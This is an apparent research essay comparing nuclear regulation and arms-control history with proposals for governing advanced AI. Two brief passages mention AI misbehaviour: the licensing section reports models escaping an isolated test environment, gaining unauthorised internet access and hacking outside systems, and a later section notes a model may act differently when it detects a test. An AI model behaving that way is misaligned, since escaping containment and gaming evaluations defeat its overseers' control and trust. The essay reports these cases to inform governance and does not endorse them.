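Three Mile Island showed how much can be missed when a plant is judged safe in advance. Regulators had concentrated on the risk of a large pipe breaking. Instead, a valve stuck open, and the instruments confused the operators, who cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected and circulated the reports. Afterwards the NRC put at least two inspectors at every plant, tightened operator training and set up an office to study operating data. Much of the later safety record is probably due more to this learning from experience than to the original licences.

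On the opposite reading, accidents, fear and regulation stifled a useful industry. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025) reports that more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, while nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. It cites a statistical analysis that links Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. Licensing had slowed before the accident. Longstreth and colleagues put the average wait for a construction permit at 13 months in 1966 and 37 months in 1970, although Walker and Wellock give a smaller increase, from about a year to over 18 months. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, and the second, which received its construction permit in 1974, took 13 years.

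These delays were expensive, but the accident and the rules that followed were not the only causes of the decline. American utilities ordered no new reactors after 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and construction costs had been rising through the 1970s. When interest revived in the 2000s, utilities applied to build 28 reactors, but a recession and cheap shale gas made most of them unattractive. Only two of the four they started have entered service.

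The quality of the rules seems to have mattered as much as their strictness. In a 1994 survey of plant employees, 41% said the NRC had retaliated when they did not do what it asked. The consultants who ran the survey found that inspectors often demanded more than the regulations required. In 1997 government auditors complained that the NRC was tolerating poor safety at some plants. In 2000, after a senator threatened to cut its budget by a third, the NRC began to grade problems by how much they affected safety, and the industry and a prominent former critic praised the result.

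The US government now largely accepts the second reading. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, accusing it of "throttling nuclear power development", and in June he dismissed a commissioner, the first time this had happened in the agency's history (American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*). In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the advisory committee's reviews to new designs and significant safety issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Longstreth and colleagues want more nuclear power and had recommended that change, but they warn that sweeping reform could slow licensing while everyone learns the new system, and could reduce public trust in the industry.

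### Licensing AI developers

Several works in Hatz's review propose a single outside body to oversee AI, modeled partly on the NRC. This body would need its own technical experts and would monitor AI systems through development, testing and use. Some versions would have private auditors check companies' management and security, while the government tests for the most dangerous capabilities.

AI regulation modelled on the two-step nuclear licence could require developers to get permission before training a model and again before releasing it. The first step matters because a model can do harm before its release, and a regulator that reviewed only finished products would act too late to prevent it. In July 2026, according to CNAS, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated testing environment, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into outside systems.

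Delay is a bigger problem. If a review took 18 months, as construction permits did by 1970 on the lower estimate, METR's time horizon would double five times before it finished. A regulator could avoid some of the delay by licensing a company's safety procedures and then checking individual models quickly, but it would have to trust the company more.

Recruitment would also be difficult, since AI companies employ many of the people who could do the reviews. A similar shortage of nuclear experts is one reason Congress left both promotion and regulation to the AEC in the 1950s. The AEC's record suggests that this was a bad tradeoff. A government that wants to win an AI race will be tempted to repeat it, because an agency responsible for winning has a reason to put off answering safety questions.

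### Proving that risks are low enough

Hatz describes a proposal by Wasil and colleagues, who want AI developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance. They call this "affirmative safety". It puts the burden of proof on the company, which cannot rely on a lack of evidence of danger.

Nuclear engineers estimate accident risks by multiplying the chances of separate failures. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, they will coincide about once in 100,000 years. But the assumption of independence can be badly wrong. In 1975 a technician using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables, and the fire nearly disabled all of one reactor's safety equipment at once. Critics thought the summary of the Nuclear Regulatory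 Commission's main study of accident risk claimed too much, and in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the commission withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

Operating experience cannot replace these calculations. To show with 95% confidence that a reactor core will be damaged less than once in 10,000 years, operators would need about 30,000 years of reactor operation without core damage ($0.9999^{30{,}000} \approx 0.05$). All the world's power reactors together have run for roughly 20,000 years, and several have melted down.

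AI developers have an advantage here, because they can test a model 30,000 times in a day. But the results hold only for situations like those tested, while people who want to misuse a model will look for others, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. Developers also have no equivalent of the physics that engineers use to calculate how hot a core will get. For now, a company can most convincingly meet a threshold by showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability even when experts try hard to bring it out. Once a model has the ability, the company must instead show that its safeguards will hold, and it may not be able to estimate credibly how likely they are to fail. A threshold would still be useful if it led the regulator to refuse permission in such cases, but the regulator would be making a judgement, much as the AEC's advisers did in 1956.

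### Liability and compulsory insurance

Trout (2024), which Hatz also covers, uses nuclear liability law as a model for handling AI catastrophes. Under a similar scheme, the law would name one party to pay for the harm, require it to carry insurance, and perhaps limit what it owed. The largest companies could afford this, since a $16 billion fund would be about 2% of the combined capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026.

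Setting the premiums would be harder. Insurers would have as little data on AI catastrophes as they had on reactor accidents in 1957, so the first figures would probably be as arbitrary as Anderson's. Victims might struggle to show which model had helped a criminal, whereas investigators can usually trace a large release of radiation to a plant. If a company had published the model's weights, liability would have to fall on either the company, which could no longer control the model, or users who might have no money.

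The nuclear scheme's most useful feature for AI may be the shared payment, which gives companies a reason to watch each other. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj called the largest AI companies "hostages of one another" and suggested that they learn from the nuclear industry's self-regulation. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects its members' plants. But there was also a regulator that could shut a plant down, so the operators' success is weak evidence that AI companies could manage without a regulator.

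Insurance would also do little about the worst outcomes. No fund could compensate people for a catastrophe on the scale that some AI researchers fear, and a company that expected to go bankrupt anyway would gain nothing by preparing for a larger bill.

### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting has the strongest support in the nuclear record, because there were warnings before Three Mile Island that nobody had put together. It requires neither an agreed threshold nor an estimate of the chance of disaster. According to Hatz's summary, Ortega (2025) recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they will report. This would make it harder for a company to exclude an embarrassing event after it happens. Reports should include near misses, since serious accidents are too rare to learn from quickly.

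A company that reports honestly may look more dangerous than one that hides its failures, so reporting probably has to be compulsory, with some protection for those who report. Some details would have to stay confidential because they could help attackers. The reports should also go to an agency that is not responsible for promoting AI. The AEC learned about the failed cooling tests promptly in 1971 but kept the results quiet because they threatened its plans.

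## The Baruch Plan and the failure of international control, 1944–1946

The scientists who lobbied Congress for civilian control of atomic energy also wanted an international agreement, since no American law could bind the Soviet Union. In June 1946, while Congress was still working on the Atomic Energy Act, the United States offered to put its atomic plants under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs. The offer had failed by the end of the year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this episode for lessons about AI, because great powers have rarely talked so seriously about avoiding an arms race in a new technology.

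### Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt

The British told Niels Bohr about the bomb project after he escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943. By early 1944 he was convinced that an arms race would follow the war unless the Allies agreed on controls beforehand. He wanted Britain and the United States to approach the Soviet Union before they used the bomb. In a July 1944 memorandum, which he later quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), he warned that "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace".

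The memorandum gave few details of how control would work. In March 1945 Bohr added that every country would need full access to scientific discoveries, and that all major industrial and military enterprises would have to be open to international supervision. A standing committee of experts would adjust the controls as the technology changed. Bohr hoped this openness would reveal secret bomb projects and build the trust the Allies needed on other questions.

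Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who then sent him to persuade Churchill, but the order of the meetings doesn't fit this account, and documents from September contradict it. That month, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note about "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project. The suggestion of telling the world about the project, with a view to international control, "is not accepted", according to the text enclosed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. A fuller copy, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), also has a clause ordering enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to stop him leaking information, "particularly to the Russians".

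A few days later Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush whether Bohr could be trusted. In *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), Bush described the president as "very much disturbed in regard to security". Ord may be relying on an earlier episode. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt's, recalled that early in 1944 Roosevelt had let Bohr tell the British that the president wanted to explore safeguards. If Roosevelt meant it, he had changed his mind by September. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Roosevelt avoided disagreeing with people to their faces, which would explain why Bohr thought their meeting had gone well.

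Secrecy had also distorted Bohr's message. Bush believed that Bohr wanted to threaten Germany with the bomb and have Britain and America control it after the war, nearly the opposite of what Bohr proposed. Bush feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with the Soviet Union, but he could not say so at a meeting where Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell was present. The next day, in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he worried that Roosevelt was making postwar policy without expert advice. When Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated text of the Hyde Park note, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of their copy.

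Ord thinks the Allies had little to lose by following Bohr's advice, since Soviet spies already had access to the technology, but he is unsure how much it would have helped prevent the Cold War. The American government also had no bombs to give up in 1944. But Bohr's plan depended on opening Soviet factories to foreigners, which Stalin later opposed. Nobody proposed the plan to Stalin before Hiroshima, so it is unknown whether he would have refused it then too.

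### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons, and called for international control. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission. Secretary of State Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American proposal. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency in Tennessee. Oppenheimer, the only nuclear physicist on the board, taught the others the science and led the drafting. In March 1946 they presented the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which the covering letter offers "not as a final plan, but as a place to begin".

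The consultants first considered a treaty banning atomic weapons, with inspectors to enforce it, and unanimously concluded that it would fail. Power stations and bombs need much the same mines, plants and materials, so a country could do most of the work for a bomb without breaking the treaty. Inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* cites an estimate that a single diffusion plant would need 300 of them. Inspectors would also have to check people, accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.

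The consultants also doubted that good scientists would take a job that consisted of checking whether other people were cheating. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind and would not know to look for new processes. The consultants thought national rivalry was an even greater problem. If every country ran its own plants, each would fear that the others were about to convert theirs to make bombs, and that fear would be a reason to start a secret programme.

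They therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments and give it to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium (a metal that reactors can turn into fissile material). It would run the mines, the refineries and all the plants that produced fissile material in quantity, including Oak Ridge and Hanford. Only the Authority would do research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers. Countries and companies could still run research reactors, make radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and eventually generate power, using fuel leased from the Authority under licence.

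This division would make cheating much easier to recognise. An inspector who found a uranium mine that the Authority did not run would not need to find out what the uranium was for, because the mine itself would be illegal. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that a country might hide a single site, but argues that nobody could hide the whole effort, from the mine to the bomb.

A government could also seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants did not expect guards to prevent this, so they wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries to ensure that the others would have similar facilities of their own. A seizure would be an unmistakable warning. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that the country responsible would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war.

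The plan's main technical weakness was "denaturing". The Authority would mix the fuel it leased with other isotopes to make it useless for bombs and hard to purify. Diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 works until someone enriches the uranium again, but nobody has found a reliable equivalent for plutonium. Within two weeks of publication, public doubts had led Groves to convene a group of scientists to review the idea, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The consultants had admitted that a country could reverse denaturing with effort, and had asked the Authority to redraw the line between safe and dangerous work as needed. But if denaturing failed, the Authority would have to run or closely watch many reactors that the consultants meant to leave to governments and companies.

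*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left most of the timetable to negotiation, except that control of raw materials had to come first. In the meantime, the American plants would stay where they were. The report assured its American readers that if the plan collapsed before it was complete, the United States would still be "in a favorable position" on atomic weapons, an advantage that Soviet readers could also see.

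### Baruch's changes and the Soviet counterproposal

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote their plan with advisers who knew little about atomic energy. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added punishment for countries that violated the agreement.

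In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of countries that broke the agreement. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a penalty, so Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving no time for long debates.

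Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought Baruch was wrong to put so much emphasis on the veto. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, and only a threat of war was likely to work. Their criticism seems right, since no voting rule could have made it safe to punish the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch had stressed the issue to the American public so often that he had little room to compromise.

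Zaidi and Dafoe also criticise Baruch for beginning with a survey of Soviet resources, but the consultants had already put raw materials first. Baruch was more explicit about the last step, saying that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. The United States continued to make bombs during the talks, and in July it tested two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

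On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An international authority that surveys and controls uranium and thorium | A treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up once controls are working | Their owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
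| Plants that make fissile material | The authority runs them | Governments keep them |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws |
| Supervision | The authority licenses and inspects other atomic work | Two committees under the Security Council, where the veto applies |

The United States could not accept the Soviet proposal, which required it to disarm within months and then trust the Soviet Union. Historians think Soviet leaders knew this and made the proposal for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Americans were also negotiating mainly for propaganda by mid-1946.

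Neither side changed its position in six months of debate, according to Atomic Archive. At the end of December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and by early 1947 it had failed.

### Why international control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined". They mean that so many things stood in the way that removing one or two would probably not have produced an agreement.

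The hardest problem was that the two countries had different things to give up. The United States had bombs and the plants to make them, while the Soviet Union's main protection was secrecy about how far its research had got and where its uranium was. Wallace told Truman in July 1946 that these two secrets were the only cards the Soviet Union held, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play on. If the Americans had abandoned the plan after the survey, they would have kept their bombs and gained a list of targets. Some American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Gromyko's plan would have put the risk on the Americans instead, because they would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme.

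A slower or more careful timetable could not easily have solved this, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. The consultants' original plan had the same problem, so Baruch's changes probably did not decide the outcome, although they made the American offer look worse.

Stalin's determination to have a bomb may have been enough to defeat any plan. He committed himself fully to the Soviet project after Hiroshima and opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, but added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American one either. This suggests that Stalin's refusal partly reflected what he expected from the Americans. The Soviet documents in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and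 Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or desirable. The documents are good evidence that Stalin was sceptical, but weaker evidence that he would have rejected every offer.

American support for international control was widespread but weak. The army was shrinking, and many officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. They also thought they had plenty of time. From late 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, whereas Bush and Conant had estimated in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves's confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which others could not question because he could not mention it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. If more officials had expected a test so soon, they would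 have seen less reason to protect the American lead, though some might have become keener on a preventive attack.

Secrecy also misled American officials about their own arsenal. In January 1946 military planners assumed the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were.

Mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union grew throughout the period as they quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. The discovery of Soviet spies early in 1946 turned many Americans against sharing anything. The campaign over the domestic atomic energy bill also took up the time of scientists who might have examined the international plans more critically. These problems hurt the talks, but even with a little more trust and better organisation, the two countries would have had the same trouble deciding who should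 disarm or open up first.

Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances might have led to an agreement. Their examples include Stalin's death in autumn 1945, less conflict over Europe and Asia, and rough equality between the United States and the Soviet Union in both nuclear and conventional forces. They caution that this is a single case in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and that historians have written much less about the Soviet side. The limited work on the Soviet side weakens the claim that failure was overdetermined, because that claim depends a good deal on what Stalin would have done. They advise readers to learn more from how people made decisions than from the result.

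Zaidi and Dafoe draw several lessons from this episode. A frightening new technology can turn an apparently naive idea into official policy within months, especially after a war has discredited ordinary politics. Such an idea needs support from officials who care mainly about national power, but they may drop it at the first setback, as Baruch did. Technical experts can shape a plan, but are often slow to respond when politicians change it. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest looking for allies among officials who are about to leave office. Stimson pressed for an agreement with the Soviet Union in a memorandum to the Cabinet just before he retired in September 1945, when the policy could add to his legacy at little personal risk.

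### An international monopoly on the most dangerous AI

Some people have proposed something like the Atomic Development Authority for AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis described a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from doing so, but companies could keep building narrower systems. In the *Financial Times* that April, Ian Hogarth, an investor who later led the British government's AI taskforce, similarly proposed that governments confine attempts at the most powerful AI to one highly secure facility, which he called "the Island".

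These proposals share the main strength of the 1946 plan. If only one body may train the most powerful models, inspectors only have to find anyone else's training run, not judge whether it is peaceful. Finding it is feasible as long as such training needs large data centres full of specialised chips.

Drawing the line between dangerous and safe work would be harder for AI than it was for uranium. The obvious method is to limit the compute used to train a model, but better algorithms let developers get the same results with less compute. Even if researchers only halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, the limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level in three years to have the same effect. The consultants expected their line to move too, but any bomb would still need kilograms of fissile material.

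The warning time would also be much shorter for AI. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants in 1946 would have needed about a year to make bombs, whereas a country that seized a data centre holding a finished model could use the model at once. A country could also copy the weights without seizing anything. Hogarth's single facility would make theft harder, but it would give its host country the advantage that the consultants tried to prevent by spreading plants around the world.

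Control of the institution would also matter more for AI than for atomic energy. The consultants and Baruch insisted that the Authority must know more about atomic energy than any country. An AI authority that met this standard would own the world's most capable systems, and its members would have strong reasons to fight over how it used them. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate against an attack, whereas the value of AI has no obvious ceiling.

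The American government owned its atomic plants in 1946, so it could offer to hand them over to international control. Governments today would first have to take over advanced AI development from private companies, whose investors would expect compensation.

Someone would also have to enforce the monopoly against countries that refused to join. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to threaten to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Such a threat against a nuclear power would be either unconvincing or extremely dangerous. Hausenloy and his colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible, although the Baruch Plan failed because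 it was not politically feasible.

### The timing of a leader's offer

Acting early had an advantage in 1946 because only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it had very few. By 1959, the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 between them, so an agreement to eliminate them would have required far more dismantling and verification.

But the American monopoly also made agreement harder, because the two sides had no equal exchange to make. Countries with similar arsenals can each scrap the same number of bombs, but in 1946 the United States had bombs and the Soviet Union had a secret research programme, so every schedule favoured one of them. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the plan let the United States go on making bombs for most of the transition. Baruch's defenders could reply that the Americans needed some protection in case the Soviet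 Union cheated. Both points were fair, and a Soviet official could reasonably conclude that the United States might never reach the last stage.

The lead also gave the United States little leverage. Byrnes initially took a hard line and expected the bomb to strengthen his position with the Soviet Union. By December 1945 he had found it was not helping and turned to international control instead.

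This is a warning for proposals that the leading country should first extend its advantage in AI and then offer to share the benefits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described such a strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would build a lead, partly by restricting rivals' access to chips, and use military superiority and a share in the benefits to win other countries over. China might see that offer much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's. The strategy might still work, because a large enough lead in AI might give the coalition power that seven bombs did not give Truman. But a rival that expected the coalition to gain such power would have more reason to race before the offer came.

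The United States and China are closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear technology in 1946. DeepSeek matched a leading American model within months, although China has much less compute. On Zaidi and Dafoe's account, this rough equality should make a balanced agreement easier. But an American proposal could still repeat Baruch's mistake, for example by starting with an inventory of every country's chips while American companies kept training larger models.

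The leader can reduce this suspicion by making an early concession that is a real sacrifice but can be reversed. In 1946 the United States could have stopped producing bombs during the talks without giving up its plants or its knowledge. The equivalent for AI might be to open American data centres to foreign inspectors first, or to delay the largest training runs for a fixed period. Stalin would probably have accepted the concession and continued his own programme. But the Americans would then have had better evidence that he was rejecting control itself and not just refusing to go first.

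## The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the end of 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to trade away. Governments gave up on international ownership and settled for a weaker arrangement that took 17 years to complete. Countries would run their own nuclear plants, and inspectors would check how the countries used the nuclear material.

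### The bargain

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed that countries with fissile material each give some to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in electricity, medicine and farming. Each contribution would leave slightly less material for bombs. Eisenhower thought the plan's great merit was that it could begin without worldwide inspection, a requirement that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

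The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957 but never became a major bank for nuclear material, because governments preferred to supply each other directly. Instead it promoted nuclear technology and applied "safeguards", the accounting, monitoring and inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. At first, safeguards covered only particular reactors and materials, usually ones a country had imported on condition that it accept inspection.

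The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and all members, including these five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice.

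The two halves of the bargain conflict because much of the civilian technology is also useful for making bombs. According to *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004), State Department planners warned in 1968 that a member could come within weeks of a nuclear arsenal by collecting fuel it described as peaceful, but their superiors filed the warning away.

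The promise to disarm is much vaguer than the promise not to acquire weapons, and it has no deadline or inspectors. The American and Russian arsenals are far smaller than in the 1980s, but the last treaty limiting them expired in February 2026.

### How safeguards work

Inspectors need to know how much missing nuclear material should worry them. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". The quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses during manufacture.

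Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argues that the agency's thresholds for the amount of nuclear material needed to make a bomb are about eight times too high, since a skilled designer could make a small bomb from about one kilogram of plutonium. He also thinks inspections are too infrequent. The agency aims to detect a diversion of plutonium metal within a month, but it estimates that a prepared country could turn the metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, so even a warning on the first day would leave diplomats little time.

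At an ordinary power reactor, checking is fairly simple. The fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count, and none should be missing. Plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder have to measure it, and every measurement has some error. The basic calculation is the same as in a warehouse:

$$\text{MUF} = (P_B + X - Y) - P_E$$

MUF is "material unaccounted for", $P_B$ is the stock at the beginning of the period, $X$ is the material received, $Y$ is the material shipped out, and $P_E$ is the stock the operator measures at the end. A plant that starts with 50 kilograms, receives 500 and ships 480 should have 70 left. If the operator finds only 66, 4 kilograms are unaccounted for, and the inspectors must decide whether someone took them or the scales were slightly inaccurate.

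Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, calculates how large a theft of plutonium would have to be for inspectors to detect it reliably at Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. That fuel contains about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium, so a typical measurement error of 1% gives the annual balance a standard deviation of about 75 kilograms. To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, inspectors can raise the alarm only when the shortfall exceeds $1.645 \times 75 \approx 123$ kilograms. For a theft to have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm, it must be twice that size, about 246 kilograms, or 30 significant quantities.

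Under the same rule, a theft of 8 kilograms would trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing was missing, so accounting would be almost useless against it. Closing the books every month would reduce the detectable loss to about 20 kilograms a month, but this is still more than two significant quantities, and a thief could take less each time.

Large discrepancies sometimes occur. By 1994 the operator of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 69 kilograms of plutonium. Most of it seems to have been dust stuck inside the equipment, and the operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment to bring the discrepancy below 10 kilograms. At Sellafield in Britain, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, and nobody noticed the leak for eight months. The accounts provided the first clue because several safety instruments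 were faulty.

Neither case involved a known theft. Inspectors also use seals, cameras and surprise visits, which can detect removals of material that the accounts cannot reveal. Few countries have plants like these, and Japan is the only country without nuclear weapons that has built a commercial one on Rokkasho's scale. For most members, the larger danger is therefore a plant that the inspectors do not know about.

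### The record

In 1963 Kennedy feared that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons" (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, though dozens more could have, and South Africa dismantled its own.

The treaty helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but it is hard to say how much. Kennedy was describing a possible spread, and many countries never wanted a bomb. American nuclear weapons protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, while South Korea and Taiwan ended secret weapons programmes under American pressure. The treaty probably helped by reassuring countries that their neighbours would also go without the bomb, and by making a secret programme a violation that others could punish.

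Atoms for Peace also helped some countries towards a bomb. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran on American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The test did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty because India had never joined it. The main suppliers responded by agreeing on common rules for nuclear exports. Vermeer thinks Atoms for Peace probably accelerated proliferation, but credits the program with many of the institutions that now limit proliferation.

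Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still came close to building a bomb. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings at the same site and elsewhere. The inspectors were following the mandate governments had given them, since the early agreements were meant to verify known facilities and gave them very little authority to look for secret ones (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

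After the war the IAEA started a programme to strengthen inspections, which led in 1997 to a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it must report much more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. More than half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have adopted the protocol, but it remains voluntary.

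Even with these powers, inspectors need to know where to look. Baker finds that the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies and has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret sites.

In North Korea, the inspectors did discover the violation. Samples they took in 1992 showed that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but governments have to decide how to respond.

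Baker concludes that the strongest version of each kind of nuclear verification has had no known major failures. This evidence is encouraging but rather limited, because few countries have tried to cheat under the strongest systems and some violations may have gone undetected.

### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, covering projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards, restrict how companies deployed them, and require audits. Companies could begin by adopting some of these requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them. Altman again raised the idea of an AI counterpart to the IAEA at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

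Calling a proposed AI regulator an "IAEA for AI" is somewhat misleading. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and it has no authority to limit the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An agency that could stop OpenAI from deploying a model would be regulating a leading AI developer, so its closest nuclear precedents are the treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missiles.

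Those treaties relied on each side inspecting the other. From 1987 the two countries exchanged lists of missiles and their locations, then checked the lists with satellites and a fixed number of on-site inspections, between 10 and 28 a year. Inspectors mostly counted and measured. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union had refused any on-site inspections for fear of spying, so the first agreements relied on satellites alone.

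Later proposals are more explicit about limiting the leaders in AI. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, well below what frontier models use. Members would move AI chips into monitored data centres and check how their owners used them.

In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a milder proposal that would start with the companies. Each would adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's figures, but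 said that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became much more capable.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk teams. The arrangement would be voluntary, like early IAEA inspections, which covered only what countries had agreed to show. It could give inspectors useful practice, but the company could withdraw the access.

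### Whether chips can play the part of fissile material

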